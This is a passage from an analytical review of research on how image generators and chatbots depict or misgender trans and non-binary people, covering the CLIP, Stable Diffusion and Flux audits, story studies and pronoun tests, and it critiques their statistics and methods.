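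A recent audit design could be adapted to test this in current models. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) uses prompts that request a story of up to 120 words about one person with a given job in a given setting. One version leaves identity open. Another requires the story to state the main character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, and to repeat all four in labelled lines at the end. "Protagonist gender: woman" would still leave open whether she is trans. An extra line for "transgender or cisgender" would remove the ambiguity that hampered Shieh and colleagues, but it would also turn an unmarked prompt into one about gender identity. Researchers would therefore have to ask the question after the model had finished an ordinary story. Even then, the model might make up an answer on the spot that had played no part in shaping the story.

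### Which faces CLIP matches with "a person"

In 2022 Robert Wolfe and Aylin Caliskan tested for markedness in CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. According to Balestri's *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), CLIP tended to match white and male faces with the plain label "person", and other faces with labels that specified race or gender.

*Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) repeated the test and sets out the steps. For white faces, they are:

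1. CLIP converts a photograph of a white person into a list of numbers.
2. It does the same for the captions "a photo of a person" and "a photo of a white person".
3. The researchers check which caption's numbers are closer to the photograph's.
4. They repeat this for every photograph of a white person and calculate how often the plain caption is closer.

CLIP scored the plain caption higher for 51%, 54% and 33% of the white faces in three image collections. In two of the collections, the share was significantly lower for the other groups tested. For example, CLIP usually scored "a photo of a Black person" higher for a Black face.

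This is a neat measure of a default, but it would be hard to adapt to gender identity. Researchers would need photographs of people whose gender identity they knew, such as the self-tagged Instagram pictures that Scheuerman and colleagues collected. They would then test whether each photograph was closer to the caption "a photo of a person" or "a photo of a cisgender person". The plain caption would probably be closer nearly every time, but mainly because "cisgender" is so rare in captions. The test on race doesn't have this problem because "white" is a common word.

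CLIP also doesn't generate images. Stable Diffusion uses a CLIP-type text encoder to interpret prompts, so a default in CLIP could affect Stable Diffusion's images, but the test doesn't measure whether it does.

### Comparing "a person" with "a person of nonbinary gender"

For *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) had Stable Diffusion 2.1 generate 50 images of "a front-facing photo of a person", and 50 each with "a person" replaced by "a man", "a woman" and "a person of nonbinary gender". They used CLIP to convert each image into numbers and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair, which is close to 1 for very similar images and close to 0 for very different ones. Comparing one prompt's 50 images with another's gives 2,500 scores, which they averaged.

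They also had people judge pairs of images, and matched the verbal ratings to ranges of scores.

| Images compared with "a person" | Average similarity | Human rating for scores in that range |
|---|---|---|
| "A man" | 0.64 | Very similar |
| "A woman" | 0.59 | Somewhat similar |
| "A person of nonbinary gender" | 0.41 | On the border between neutral and somewhat dissimilar |

Ghosh and Caliskan conclude that Stable Diffusion treats binary genders as the default and non-binary people as exceptions. An advantage of their method is that it doesn't require anyone to guess the gender of a face, which they feared could misgender people. But the 0.41 figure comes from comparing images with the model's own images of non-binary people, which may not resemble many real non-binary people.

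A low similarity score between the images for "a person" and those for a prompt that says "nonbinary" shows that naming the identity changed the images a great deal, but it doesn't measure how many people in the unmarked images a viewer might take to be non-binary. If the model gave everyone green hair and a half-shaved head when the prompt said "nonbinary", the score would be low even if a third of the people in the unmarked images looked androgynous. If the word "nonbinary" had no effect on the images, the score would be high. That would appear to show that "a person" included non-binary people, although the model had done nothing to represent them.

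The score also depends on what else is in the prompt. When Ghosh and Caliskan compared people from the USA, similarity to the non-binary images rose to 0.51, against 0.66 for men. For people from Asia the figures were 0.43 and 0.77, a gap more than twice as wide. The model probably combined "nonbinary" with some places in a more stereotyped way than with others, since non-binary people in Asia don't, as far as anyone knows, look less like their neighbours than non-binary Americans do.

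Ghosh and Caliskan recognise that biases in CLIP could affect their scores, but argue that the measure suits Stable Diffusion because the model also uses CLIP. That is reasonable, although the overlap makes it harder to separate bias in the images from bias in CLIP's scoring. None of their prompts used the words "transgender" or "cisgender", so the study provides no direct evidence on trans people.

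### Two commercial image models in 2026

Balestri's study is much larger but limited to unmarked prompts. It tested the versions of Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 available on 28 January 2026. Balestri wrote four prompts that most people would treat as interchangeable, added the word "photorealistic" to each, and ran each one 400 times per model, for 3,200 images. The program DeepFace then classified every face as a man or a woman.

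| Prompt | Women, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | Women, GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "A human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| "A person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| "An individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| "Someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |
| All four | 93.7% | 29.4% |

The two models have opposite defaults. Ghosh and Caliskan found that "a person" most resembles a man in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but that evidently isn't true of all image models. Balestri treated both models as black boxes and didn't establish why they differ. Training data, tuning and prompt rewriting could all contribute.

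Changing the prompt from "a human being" to "someone" raised the share of women in GPT Image 1.5's images from under 1% to nearly three-quarters. An audit that used only one of these prompts would have misjudged the model's general tendency. Wording could also affect how models depict gender identity, so a test of the cisgender default needs several differently worded prompts that omit it.

None of the percentages measures gender identity. A generator that matched a base rate of 0.8% would include about 26 trans people among 3,200. DeepFace would label each of them, and anyone meant to be non-binary, as a man or a woman. Balestri therefore describes the labels as perceived presentation, not identity.

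Other details suggest a narrow range of presentation. Balestri noticed that the women often wore visible make-up such as blush, while the men seldom did. DeepFace classified more than 96% of the people as white, and their average estimated age was 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT. All twenty people in the ten holiday couples that Ball got from ChatGPT in September 2026 were white and thin, and looked to be in their late twenties or early thirties. As in the earlier audits, this narrow range suggests that the models leave out people with an unconventional gender presentation, whether trans or cisgender, but not that they leave out trans people in general.

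Counting finished pictures also leaves out the requests that a system refuses. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a slide by a queer artist who tried 24 times to get pictures of "intimacy" from DALL-E 3, an earlier OpenAI image model. The artist laid the results over a photograph of two men kissing at a protest and left gaps for the five attempts that the moderation system blocked. The slide was meant as criticism, not measurement. But if moderation blocks some kinds of people more often than others, anyone auditing only the remaining pictures would mistake the filter's effect for the image model's default.

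## What models produce when the prompt names a gender identity

Adding a word such as "transgender" to a prompt usually changes the output. In early image models it also produced nudity, flags and cartoonish figures, and in chatbots' stories it tends to make the character's identity the subject. These effects weaken the "just ask" argument that a cisgender default does no harm because users can get a trans character by adding a word. Most of the evidence on images comes from models several generations old, and newer studies rarely use the word "transgender".

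### 984 annotated images

Ungless and colleagues ran their 231 prompts on the image models DALL·E mini (a small open model), OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5. They requested four images per prompt from each model, 2,772 in all, and annotators labelled 984 of them.

Six annotators based in Europe each labelled a separate batch of about 150 images, so most images had only one annotator. To measure agreement, two of them also labelled the same additional 100 images. Their Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They agreed completely on whether an image showed a person, but alpha was only 0.56 for whether it showed a flag.

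The annotators rated realism on a four-point scale and noted features such as visible faces, bare torsos or crotches, text or symbols, and flags. Ungless and colleagues drew these features from research on dehumanisation. For example, a cartoon may reinforce the belief that an identity isn't real, and a flag may appear where a person should be.

| Feature | Identity words in the prompt | Share of images | Test against prompts that leave identity out |
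|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | Two-spirit | 14% | p = 0.009 |
| Nudity | Trans, transgender | 12% | p = 0.016 |
| Nudity | Cisgender | 8% | Not reported |
| Flags | Queer | 18% | p < 0.001 |
| Flags | Latinx | 15% | Not reported |
| Flags | Trans, transgender | 12% | Not reported |
| Text or symbols | Non-binary terms | 28% | p = 0.038 |

The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. A strict correction for four tests would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, and only the results for "queer" flags and two-spirit nudity would remain significant. The flag result also depends on the question annotators agreed on least. Images from the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so four of them provide less information than four independent observations.

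Some of the flags may come from one template, "A demonstration of a group of … people practicing their rights", where a flag is unsurprising. Roughly a tenth of the trans prompts used it, which could explain most of the 12% for trans words but not the 18% for "queer".

Average realism scores differed modestly: 2.7 for ordinary words such as "man" and "woman", 2.8 for "latinx" and 2.2 for "two-spirit". All are fairly low, partly because another template specifies a vector illustration.

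The annotators didn't count some of the most striking faults. All three models often drew two people for "two-spirit", apparently taking the "two" literally, and dressed them in an approximation of traditional Indigenous clothing. Pictures of trans people often combined a beard with long hair. In the DALL·E 2 images that Ungless and colleagues show for "Transgender woman at a corporate event", every woman is white and has features usually considered masculine, such as facial hair or a muscular frame. An essay from Ashoka University, *AI Image Generators Grapple with Transness*, calls DALL·E 2's pictures of a transgender woman outdated and clichéd.

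Some trans women do look like this, as Ungless and colleagues note. The problem is that a user who asked for a trans woman got only images like these. There are also only a handful of images, and without a count, it is impossible to tell how often DALL·E 2 produced a trans woman who looked like her cisgender colleagues.

### What the word "cisgender" changed

Ungless and colleagues found nudity in 8% of the images for "cisgender" prompts, which they considered high. This suggests that "a cisgender man" doesn't produce the same pictures as "a man". They ran their significance tests only against prompts that omit gender identity, which they regard as the most meaningful comparison because those prompts represent the norm. That comparison is right for measuring the effect of adding "transgender" to a prompt, but it can't separate the effect of that identity from the effect of mentioning gender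 identity at all.

The rules for combining words suggest a rough estimate of 250 annotated images from trans prompts, 130 from unmarked ones and 120 from "cisgender" ones. Based on the p-values, the nudity rate for unmarked prompts was probably 4% or 5%. The 8% rate for "cisgender" prompts would then be about halfway between the unmarked and trans rates, so roughly half of the increase would come just from mentioning gender identity. But 8% of 120 is only about ten images, so chance could explain the difference between "cisgender" prompts and either of the other groups.

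Ungless and colleagues suspect that the fragment "gender" triggered the nudity. This is a guess, but a reasonable one, because "transgender" also contains the fragment. Another possible explanation is that the model associates "cisgender" with trans people, because the word appears mostly in writing about them.

The first explanation is easy to test, because "trans" doesn't contain the fragment. If the fragment is responsible, "a transgender woman" should produce more nudity than "a trans woman". Ungless and colleagues used both words but pooled the results. They share the images on request, so another researcher could compare the two words. If the cause is how the model splits words, developers might not fix the problem by adding better pictures of trans people to the training data.

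### Pictures that filters blocked

Stable Diffusion has a safety filter that replaces an image with a black square when it detects sexual content. Ungless and colleagues got black squares for prompts including "A woman" and "Transgender man at a corporate event", and "transgender" was the identity most often affected. The same prompt could return three pictures and one black square, so the filter was reacting to the image rather than the prompt.

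The filter blocks some harmless images and misses some pornographic ones. *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022) reports that the filter blacked out 1.76% of a large set of images, including some for "System Clock", so a black square doesn't prove that the image contained nudity. In the experiment by Ungless and colleagues, the filter let through pornographic images, some of which showed genitals graphically. Since nobody can record nudity in a black square, the nudity rates above are probably too low, especially for "transgender".

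DALL·E 2 returned a safety message instead of an image for several prompts built on "Portrait of a smiling … stroking … dog lying on couch" when they contained "trans", "transgender" or "cisgender". The same template worked with plain "man", "woman" or "person". Ungless and colleagues suspect that the system reacted to "stroking" next to a word about trans status, although it allowed some of those combinations. The refusals for "cisgender" again suggest that mentioning gender identity was enough to trigger a block.

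It isn't clear whether current image products still do this. In earlier research, Balestri found that ChatGPT-4o moderated sexual and female-specific content more strictly than violent or male-specific content, but that finding doesn't concern trans people. The nearest recent evidence is about text. Stranisci and colleagues tested guardrails and found that they flagged transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones.

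### Purple hair and pink hair

In April 2024, Wired published Reece Rogers's *Here's How Generative AI Depicts Queer People*, which covered the image generators DALL-E 3 and Midjourney and OpenAI's video model Sora. Taylor and colleagues write that it found highly stereotypical pictures of queer people, for instance with purple hair. According to GZERO Media, Wired also found that image generators tended to show white people when the prompt didn't specify ethnicity.

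Xtra's *How AI image generators fail queer and trans people* reports that the Cass Review, a 2024 report on trans healthcare in the UK, used AI-generated images of trans youth. In another article, Xtra complained that the images suggest all non-binary young people have short pink hair. Xtra also quotes Wired on the stereotypes that generators produce for other groups, such as lesbians with nose rings and stern expressions.

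Dyed hair is a less serious fault than unrequested nudity, and many non-binary people do dye their hair. The examples from 2024 suggest that models gave dyed hair to nearly every non-binary person they depicted, but measuring how often would require a count like the one Ungless and colleagues made.

### A Flux model that mostly ignored "non-binary"

A model can also fail by barely changing its output when the prompt names an identity. In *Exclusive Flux* (2025), Vonderhaar, Taylor and colleagues asked for photographs of "a romantic couple," then added details to the prompt one at a time. They generated 160 images per prompt and sorted the couples by appearance.

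| Added to "a romantic couple" | Man and woman | Two women | Two men | At least one non-binary-looking person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.9% | 3.1% | 0% | 0% |
| "non-binary" | 85.6% | 4.4% | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| "LGBTQ+" | 80.6% | 1.9% | 13.8% | 3.8% |
| "same-sex" | 82.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| "at a Pride Parade" | 75.0% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 7.5% |
| "queer" | 57.5% | 0.6% | 35.6% | 6.3% |
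| "lesbian" | 24.4% | 74.4% | 0% | 1.3% |
| "gay" | 17.5% | 0% | 79.4% | 3.1% |

Vonderhaar and colleagues conclude that the model is unfamiliar with the term "non-binary". Two non-binary people may look like a man and a woman, so comparing prompts is more informative than judging any single picture. Adding "non-binary" lowered the share of apparently straight couples by only 11 percentage points, compared with 73 for "lesbian". Placing the couple at a Pride parade without naming any identity produced 12 images of non-binary-looking people, compared with 6 when the prompt included the word "non-binary".

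About 98% of the people the researchers classified as non-binary were masculine-looking people in feminine clothing. Either the model nearly always depicted non-binary people this way, or the researchers recognised only this look as non-binary, and the percentages don't show which.

Rewording the prompt didn't reliably help. "Two female-presenting people" worked just as well as "lesbian", but "two male-presenting people" produced two men in only 49% of images, compared with 79% for "gay". The prompt "same-sex" mostly returned pornographic images of straight couples. Changing it to "same-gender" reduced the pornography, but 92.5% of the couples still looked straight. The word "sex" apparently triggered the pornography regardless of what the phrase meant, which makes it a little more plausible that the word "gender" triggered nudity in the older models.

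Nudity remained a problem in images of gay men, 54% of whom were at least partly undressed, compared with 15% of men in straight couples. The study used Fluxmania V, apparently a user-made variant of Flux, so standard Flux may behave differently. None of the study's 30 prompts included "transgender" or "cisgender".

### Which faults persist in newer image models

Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, tested the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 and F-Lite, which its developers trained only on pictures marked as safe for work. Their prompts described a man, a woman or a non-binary person in flattering, neutral or unflattering terms, such as "A non-binary person with large ears". Sixty social media users in the UK rated 1,200 of the pictures, with three ratings for each.

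Dinkar and colleagues write in their abstract that pictures of non-binary people looked younger and more sexualised, but their detailed results are narrower. Pictures of non-binary people scored higher for sexual content only when the description was unflattering, and only in comparison with pictures of neutrally described women, which scored unusually low. Pictures of men also scored higher than those of neutrally described women, whether the men's description was flattering or unflattering. The study therefore doesn't show that these models sexualise non-binary people more than men.

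The evidence on age is stronger. Unflattering prompts about non-binary people produced younger-looking figures than any of the prompts about women. Raters also found images from neutral prompts less realistic for non-binary people than for men, so the realism gap seen in older models may persist in some form.

Published tests of how GPT Image, Gemini or current video models respond to "a transgender woman" are hard to find. Recent audits of commercial models mostly count men and women. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), for example, found that OpenAI's GPT-image-1 depicted 80% of programmers as men, compared with 97% to 100% in older open models. The 80% figure could be off by nearly 20 percentage points because it is based on only 20 images per occupation. Still, defaults evidently change between model generations, so the 12% nudity rate for trans prompts may not apply to a model released in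 2026.

| Fault in the early models | Newer evidence | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity for trans and two-spirit words | Vonderhaar and colleagues found it for gay men; Dinkar and colleagues' results for non-binary people are mixed | Unknown for "transgender" |
| Less realistic pictures | Dinkar and colleagues found a gap between non-binary people and men | Persists in one comparison |
| Flags and symbols | Wired's examples had dyed hair | Unknown |
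| Mostly white people | Raters judged 86.5% of Dinkar and colleagues' images to show lighter skin | Persists |
| Two people for "two-spirit" | None found | Unknown |
| Masculine features for trans women | None found | Unknown |

None of these faults has clearly disappeared. Crude, cartoonish figures have probably become rarer because current models are much better at generating photorealistic images of people. Better rendering wouldn't by itself remove a stereotype, and might make it more convincing.

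### Characters defined by their gender

Language models avoid some of these problems because they can respond to an identity word without producing an image of a person. The usual complaint about their output is that non-binary characters are defined entirely by being non-binary.

*Marked Personas* collected 90 descriptions from GPT-3.5 and 90 from GPT-4 for each of 15 groups, which combined five ethnicities with "man", "woman" or "nonbinary person". The researchers then looked for words that were significantly more common in descriptions of one group than in descriptions of the group they treated as the default, which for gender was "man".

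Aside from ordinary pronouns, the words that distinguished non-binary people were nearly all about gender: "identity", "norms", "expectations", "androgynous", "pronouns", "societal". The words for men included "beard", "jawline", "shirt", "sports" and "jeans". "Embrace" and "authentic" distinguished only non-binary groups. *Marked Personas* suggests that efforts to avoid bias may have introduced these two words, replacing an insulting stereotype with a flattering one.

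Descriptions of non-binary people also contained many negatives, such as "neither" and "nor", which define someone by what they are not. The researchers point out that the label "nonbinary" is itself a negation, so the wording of the label alone may explain the negatives.

This method exaggerates how much the descriptions focus on gender identity, because it picks out the words that differ between groups and discards those they share. If every description mentioned coffee, hiking and a job in accounting, and the nonbinary ones added a sentence about pronouns, only the pronouns would appear in the results. A request to describe yourself as a nonbinary person also invites some mention of gender. Judging how far identity dominates the descriptions requires reading what the characters do in them.

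### A non-binary person buys a car

In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT for stories about a person buying a car, getting through college, applying for jobs or simply having experiences. They also tried each prompt with "person" replaced by "man", "woman" or "non-binary person". They ran each prompt ten times, producing 40 stories per wording.

The stories about men and women mostly concerned money and work. Unemployment came up eight times for men, and financial constraints nine times for women. The most frequent difficulty for non-binary characters was misgendering, which came up 13 times. Their goals often involved advocating for inclusion or expressing their true selves. One of these characters, Jordan, liked a car for its ability to meet diverse needs, "a reflection of their fluid identity".

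ChatGPT used "resilience" 21 times in stories about non-binary people and 27 times in stories about women, so the word was part of its general style and not reserved for gender minorities. The stories about "a person" were more generic than the rest. ChatGPT used "she" in 22 of them, "he" in 15 and no pronoun in three, while it consistently used "they" for non-binary characters. In this small sample, users who wanted a non-binary character had to ask for one, and those who asked were likely to get a story about being non-binary.

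Gaba and colleagues also interviewed 25 people about bias in ChatGPT: nine non-binary or trans people, eight cisgender women and eight cisgender men. The non-binary and trans participants described some responses as condescending and stereotypical. The cisgender women objected to emotional and traditional portrayals of women, and the cisgender men noticed a lack of diversity but had fewer concerns. Because the groups were so small, the interviews are more useful for identifying complaints than for estimating how common they are. They do show that some of the people depicted, and not only outside critics, object to the emphasis on identity.

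Neither *Marked Personas* nor Gaba and colleagues asked for a trans or cisgender character, so their results can't show how models would write a trans woman in a story, or whether calling a character "cisgender" would also make gender the subject.

### The same conversations with cisgender and straight characters

*Unequal Voices* (Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar, 2025; since revised to cover newer models) compares the texts that models produce from three kinds of description. Some descriptions leave identity out ("a woman"), some state that the person is cisgender or straight ("a cis woman"), and some name a queer identity, a category that includes trans, non-binary, gay and lesbian people. The study tested four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) in five settings: renting a home, seeing a doctor, chatting with a friend, talking to a supervisor and requesting a recommendation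 letter. Each model produced 18,600 texts per setting.

Ghosal and colleagues asked models playing a friend questions such as "How are you planning on spending the upcoming holidays?" Google's Gemma 3 talked about a small gathering with ageing parents when it played a cis man. When it played a gay man, it complained about an aunt who had asked whether his boyfriend was "just a friend". Neither answer is objectionable by itself, but the researchers were looking for a pattern across thousands of such answers.

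They removed the identity terms from the texts, trained a simple program on half of them, and had it guess which kind of description had produced each of the rest. In the conversations with friends, it identified the following shares correctly:

| Model | Queer identity | Stated cisgender or straight | Identity left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 94% | 83% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 91% | 83% |
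| gpt-oss-120b | 79% | 48% | 34% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 81% | 66% | 33% |

Ghosal and colleagues take the higher figures for queer identities as evidence that those texts carry more signs of identity. But they used 20 queer phrases, nine cisgender or straight ones and only three that left identity out. A program like this tends to choose the most common category, so the imbalance could partly explain the order of the columns. However, prompts that left identity out supplied less than a tenth of the texts, and the program still recognised 76% of those that Gemma wrote. It could hardly have done so unless stating "cis" or "straight" had also changed the text.

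A second test doesn't have this weakness. Ghosal and colleagues sorted the texts by topic and measured how much the mix of topics differed between each pair of groups. All the differences were statistically significant, including the difference between texts for explicitly cisgender or straight people and texts for people whose identity the prompt omitted. So "cisgender" isn't a neutral control for text, just as it isn't for pictures. But the queer texts also differed significantly from both of these groups, so adding a modifier can't explain the whole effect.

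The subject matter is more revealing than the scores. Queer patients talked disproportionately about sexual health or medical transition, while other patients had a broader range of complaints. Ghosal and colleagues compare this to "trans broken arm syndrome", in which a trans patient who sees a doctor about something unrelated, such as a broken arm, has to answer questions about their transition. In the other settings, queer characters more often brought up pronouns, discrimination and family conflict.

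Human readers also noticed signs of identity. LGBTQ+ annotators read 204 texts each from Gemma and Llama, half of them about queer characters, with the identity terms removed. Ghosal and colleagues estimate that 38% of Gemma's queer texts and 74% of Llama's contained unmistakable signs of identity. The remaining texts gave readers few clues about identity.

Recommendation letters were the exception, because all three groups shared many topics. This suggests that models can avoid focusing on a stated identity when the task gives them plenty else to write about. Asking for a trans accountant worried about a deadline may therefore work better than just asking for a trans person, although Ghosal and colleagues didn't test this.

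They define a fair result as one in which queer characters have the full range of human experience, except where their lives really do differ. This definition allows a trans employee to mention misgendering more often than a cisgender one does, but doesn't specify how much more often. Only six of the 20 queer phrases contained "trans" or "transgender", so the overall figures may reflect gay, lesbian and non-binary characters more than trans ones.

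### Legal and medical terms in 504 answers

The most recent test used questions about trans people as a group. *Revealed* (Parsons, 2026), an investigation for the British newsletter QueerAF, reports on 168 questions put to Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Parsons and the researcher Chloe Turner based the questions on a survey of QueerAF's readers. Of the 504 answers, 94% contained at least one legal or medical term, such as the Equality Act, the Cass Review or the NHS.

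Turner argues that the models' apparently neutral answers treat trans lives as something for courts and clinics to judge, and neglect what trans people know about themselves. An answer can cite rulings and reports accurately and still have this fault. All three models' answers about why some people are transgender included biological factors, and Claude's and Gemini's also included psychological ones.

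The 94% figure is weak evidence for the argument because an answer counted if it contained just one term. Chatbots often write long answers, and if each paragraph independently had a 30% chance of containing such a term, an eight-paragraph answer would have a 94% chance of containing at least one. A passing mention of the NHS in an answer about friendship would count the same as an answer entirely about diagnosis.

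The questions also covered healthcare, policy, politics, history, safety and personal experience. A good answer about healthcare in Britain would mention the NHS or use medical terms, so the overall figure includes answers where such language is expected. Parsons writes that the legal and medical framing appeared even in answers to unrelated questions, and those answers are better evidence. A separate percentage for questions about history and personal experience would be much more persuasive than the overall figure.

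Interpreting the figure also requires a comparison group. Answers about disabled people, immigrants or pregnant women might contain legal or medical terms nearly as often, since chatbots tend to cite official sources. Researchers could write matched questions about several groups and measure how much of each answer concerns law or medicine. They could also ask trans readers whether each answer addressed the question, without telling them which model wrote it.

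## What models infer from pronouns, names and medical details

A prompt can suggest that someone is trans or nonbinary without saying so, for example by using "he" for someone named Abigail, mentioning a man's pregnancy, or using "they" for one person. A model may follow the cue, or it may assume the person is cisgender and contradict the prompt. Most of the research is on text, and much of it tests pronouns, which are easy to check automatically.

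### The Riley sketches

One of Gillespie's 2023 prompts was for a short biographical sketch of Riley, a victim of high-school bullying who didn't fit in and eventually found someone to help. The prompt contains no pronouns, and Riley is a common name for both boys and girls that non-binary young people often choose for themselves. A story about not fitting in at school also gives a model an obvious opportunity to make Riley trans or non-binary.

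| Pronouns for Riley | Sketches | Share | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| They | 90 | 46% | ChatGPT and Bing's balanced mode |
| He | 43 | 22% | Bard |
| She | 12 | 6% | Bard |
| None, or almost none | 52 | 26% | Bing's creative mode |

The default evidently depended on the product. Bing's creative mode avoided pronouns so persistently that it wrote "locked Rileyself" in two sketches where Riley hides in a bathroom. Gillespie attributes this to the companies' deliberate efforts to handle pronouns carefully.

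The plots didn't show the same care. Nearly all the sketches give a reason for the bullying, usually Riley's shyness, style or outsider status. None of the 197 gives gender identity as the reason, so the true rate was probably below about 1.5%. Five give sexuality as the reason, and two of those used details from a news story about a real Riley that Bing had found online.

A model may use "they" only because the prompt leaves Riley's gender open, so the 90 sketches that use the pronoun don't necessarily all describe a non-binary person.

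How strongly "they" suggests that someone is non-binary depends on how often the writer uses it for other people. *I'm fully who I am* (Ovalle, Jaggers and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 survey in which 76% of trans and non-binary respondents favoured "they". As a rough calculation, a population of 100,000 would include about 140 non-binary people at the Canadian census rate, and about 106 of them would use "they" if the survey figure applied. If writers also called 5% of everyone else "they", only about 2% of the people called "they" would be non-binary. If writers did so for 0.1% of everyone else, the share would be about half. "They" is therefore a weak cue in a sketch of a stranger, but a strong one when the writer clearly knows the person well.

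### How a misgendering test works

When a prompt states someone's pronouns, it is much clearer what the model should write. *MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023) tests models with sentences built from templates. One example states that Aamari's pronouns are "xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself" and that Aamari has published a book, then continues, "Please go to … book signing event next week." The missing word should be "xyr", a form of the *neopronoun* "xe" (a pronoun coined as an alternative to the established ones).

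The test has three steps:

1. The researchers fill the gap with the matching form from each of 11 sets of pronouns, including "his", "her", "their" and "xyr".
2. The model calculates how probable each version is.
3. The researchers take the most probable version as the model's answer and compare it with the stated pronouns.

GPT-J, an open model from 2021, chose "their". Researchers testing commercial chatbots can't see all the probabilities, so they usually ask for the missing word instead.

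### Results for models from 2024 and 2025

*Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on five newer models in July 2025. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt included no worked examples.

| Model | He | She | They | Xe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 95.2 | 98.2 | 96.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2 | 94.1 | 99.1 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3 | 86.4 | 94.2 | 71.5 |
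| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8 | 88.8 | 64.4 | 55.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0 | 15.7 | 24.0 | 46.5 |

GPT-4o and Claude followed "they" and "xe" at least as reliably as "he" and "she". DeepSeek's low scores probably reflect trouble with the task itself, since it also failed on "he". With a few worked examples in the prompt, it scored 77.9% for "he" and 99.7% for "they".

This is an easy test for a capable model, because the prompt can list every form of the pronoun and the model only has to copy the right one. Tang and colleagues also used a harder test, in which the name and the pronoun may suggest different genders. A typical item describes Alex as emotional, adds "Xe cried loudly and often", and asks whether Alex is most likely male, female or non-binary.

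The most striking errors came from items that paired women's names with masculine pronouns. GPT-4o correctly answered "male" for 98.2% of these items, Qwen2.5-72B for 52.8% and Claude for 41.7%. For the rest, the models either followed the name or chose "non-binary", and the accuracy figures don't distinguish between these two errors.

The answer key is also questionable. It counts "non-binary" as the only correct answer for anyone with a neopronoun, but Hossain and colleagues warn that pronouns don't reveal a person's gender identity. A trans woman may use "xe", for example. The test doesn't offer "transgender" as an answer either, even though a man being called Abigail suggests fairly strongly that he is trans. It therefore measures whether a pronoun outweighs a name, but doesn't measure whether a model infers that someone may be trans.

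People seldom state anyone's pronouns in ordinary writing. For *ProText* (2026), Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues had 100 people write 640 short texts, mostly messages and emails, about someone with a specified name, title, job or family role. In April 2025, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote each text as journalism and as comedy. The researchers counted it as an error when a model changed a person's stated gender or added "he" or "she" where the original had "they" or no pronoun.

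When the original used "he" or "she", the models misgendered the person in under 5% of cases. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models commonly added a gender that followed stereotypes, using "she" for nurses and "he" for doctors. For neutral descriptions such as "healthcare worker", the models chose "he" more often than "she".

One text calls a Mrs Thompson "they" throughout. GPT-4o's news version changes this to "she", except in a quotation. Another text uses "they" for a neighbour called Mr Jackson, and Gemini replaces this one person with a family, "the Jacksons". A human editor might make the same changes, since "Mrs" suggests a woman and an unexpected "they" can look like a mistake. But if someone with a conventional title is non-binary, the edited text no longer shows it, whether a human or a model made the change.

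The models made similar assumptions about couples. When a writer announced a marriage to Kelsey and looked forward to calling "her my wife", Gemini made the writer a man, although the original doesn't give the writer's gender.

When Tang and colleagues' prompts declared "they" as a person's pronoun, GPT-4o got it right 98% of the time, yet it often replaced "they" in texts that used the pronoun without declaring it. The tasks differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that the model treats "they" as wording it can change unless the prompt declares it. Both studies used models that are now well over a year old, so current ones may do better.

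### Why a model loses track of a pronoun

A model may process a cue correctly and still not act on it. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) studied texts that introduce a technician as "they", mention a customer who is "she", and then leave a pronoun blank in "The technician said that … had completed the repair." A model could write "they" because the text links that word to the technician, "she" because it is the most recent pronoun, or "he" because of the stereotype that technicians are men.

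The researchers tested which process was at work by giving a model two versions of the text. They copied part of its internal calculation for one version into its calculation for the other and checked whether the chosen pronoun changed as each explanation predicted. All three processes appeared in open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. A weighted combination of the three accounted for 91% to 99.5% of the models' choices, which no single process explained alone.

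A model's default can therefore override a stated pronoun as a text gets longer. Trinley and colleagues cite earlier research in which adding one sentence about another person lowered models' accuracy by 34%, while human readers made almost no mistakes. A story with several characters gives a model many more chances to get a non-binary character's pronouns wrong. The experiment covered only "he", "she" and "they", and a large commercial chatbot may keep track of pronouns better than the models tested.

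Results also depend on how researchers measure misgendering. *Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods on the same six open models. One uses the pronoun to which the model assigns the highest probability, as in the Aamari example. The other uses the first pronoun the model writes when it continues the text. The methods disagreed on 20.2% of all items and 24.2% of items with "xe".

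The researchers then read 2,400 continuations themselves. Models often repeated the person's name instead of using a pronoun, as Bing had done with Riley. An automatic test counts this as success because no wrong pronoun appears. Some models also contradicted the prompt with words other than pronouns, for instance by stating that "Elizabeth is a girl" after a declaration that Elizabeth's pronouns were "he/him/his". To a reader, that declaration suggests that Elizabeth may be a trans man, but the model relied on the name. Subramonian and colleagues caution that whether "girl" is wrong depends on the person, since some people who use "he" may accept it.

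### Results from 2023

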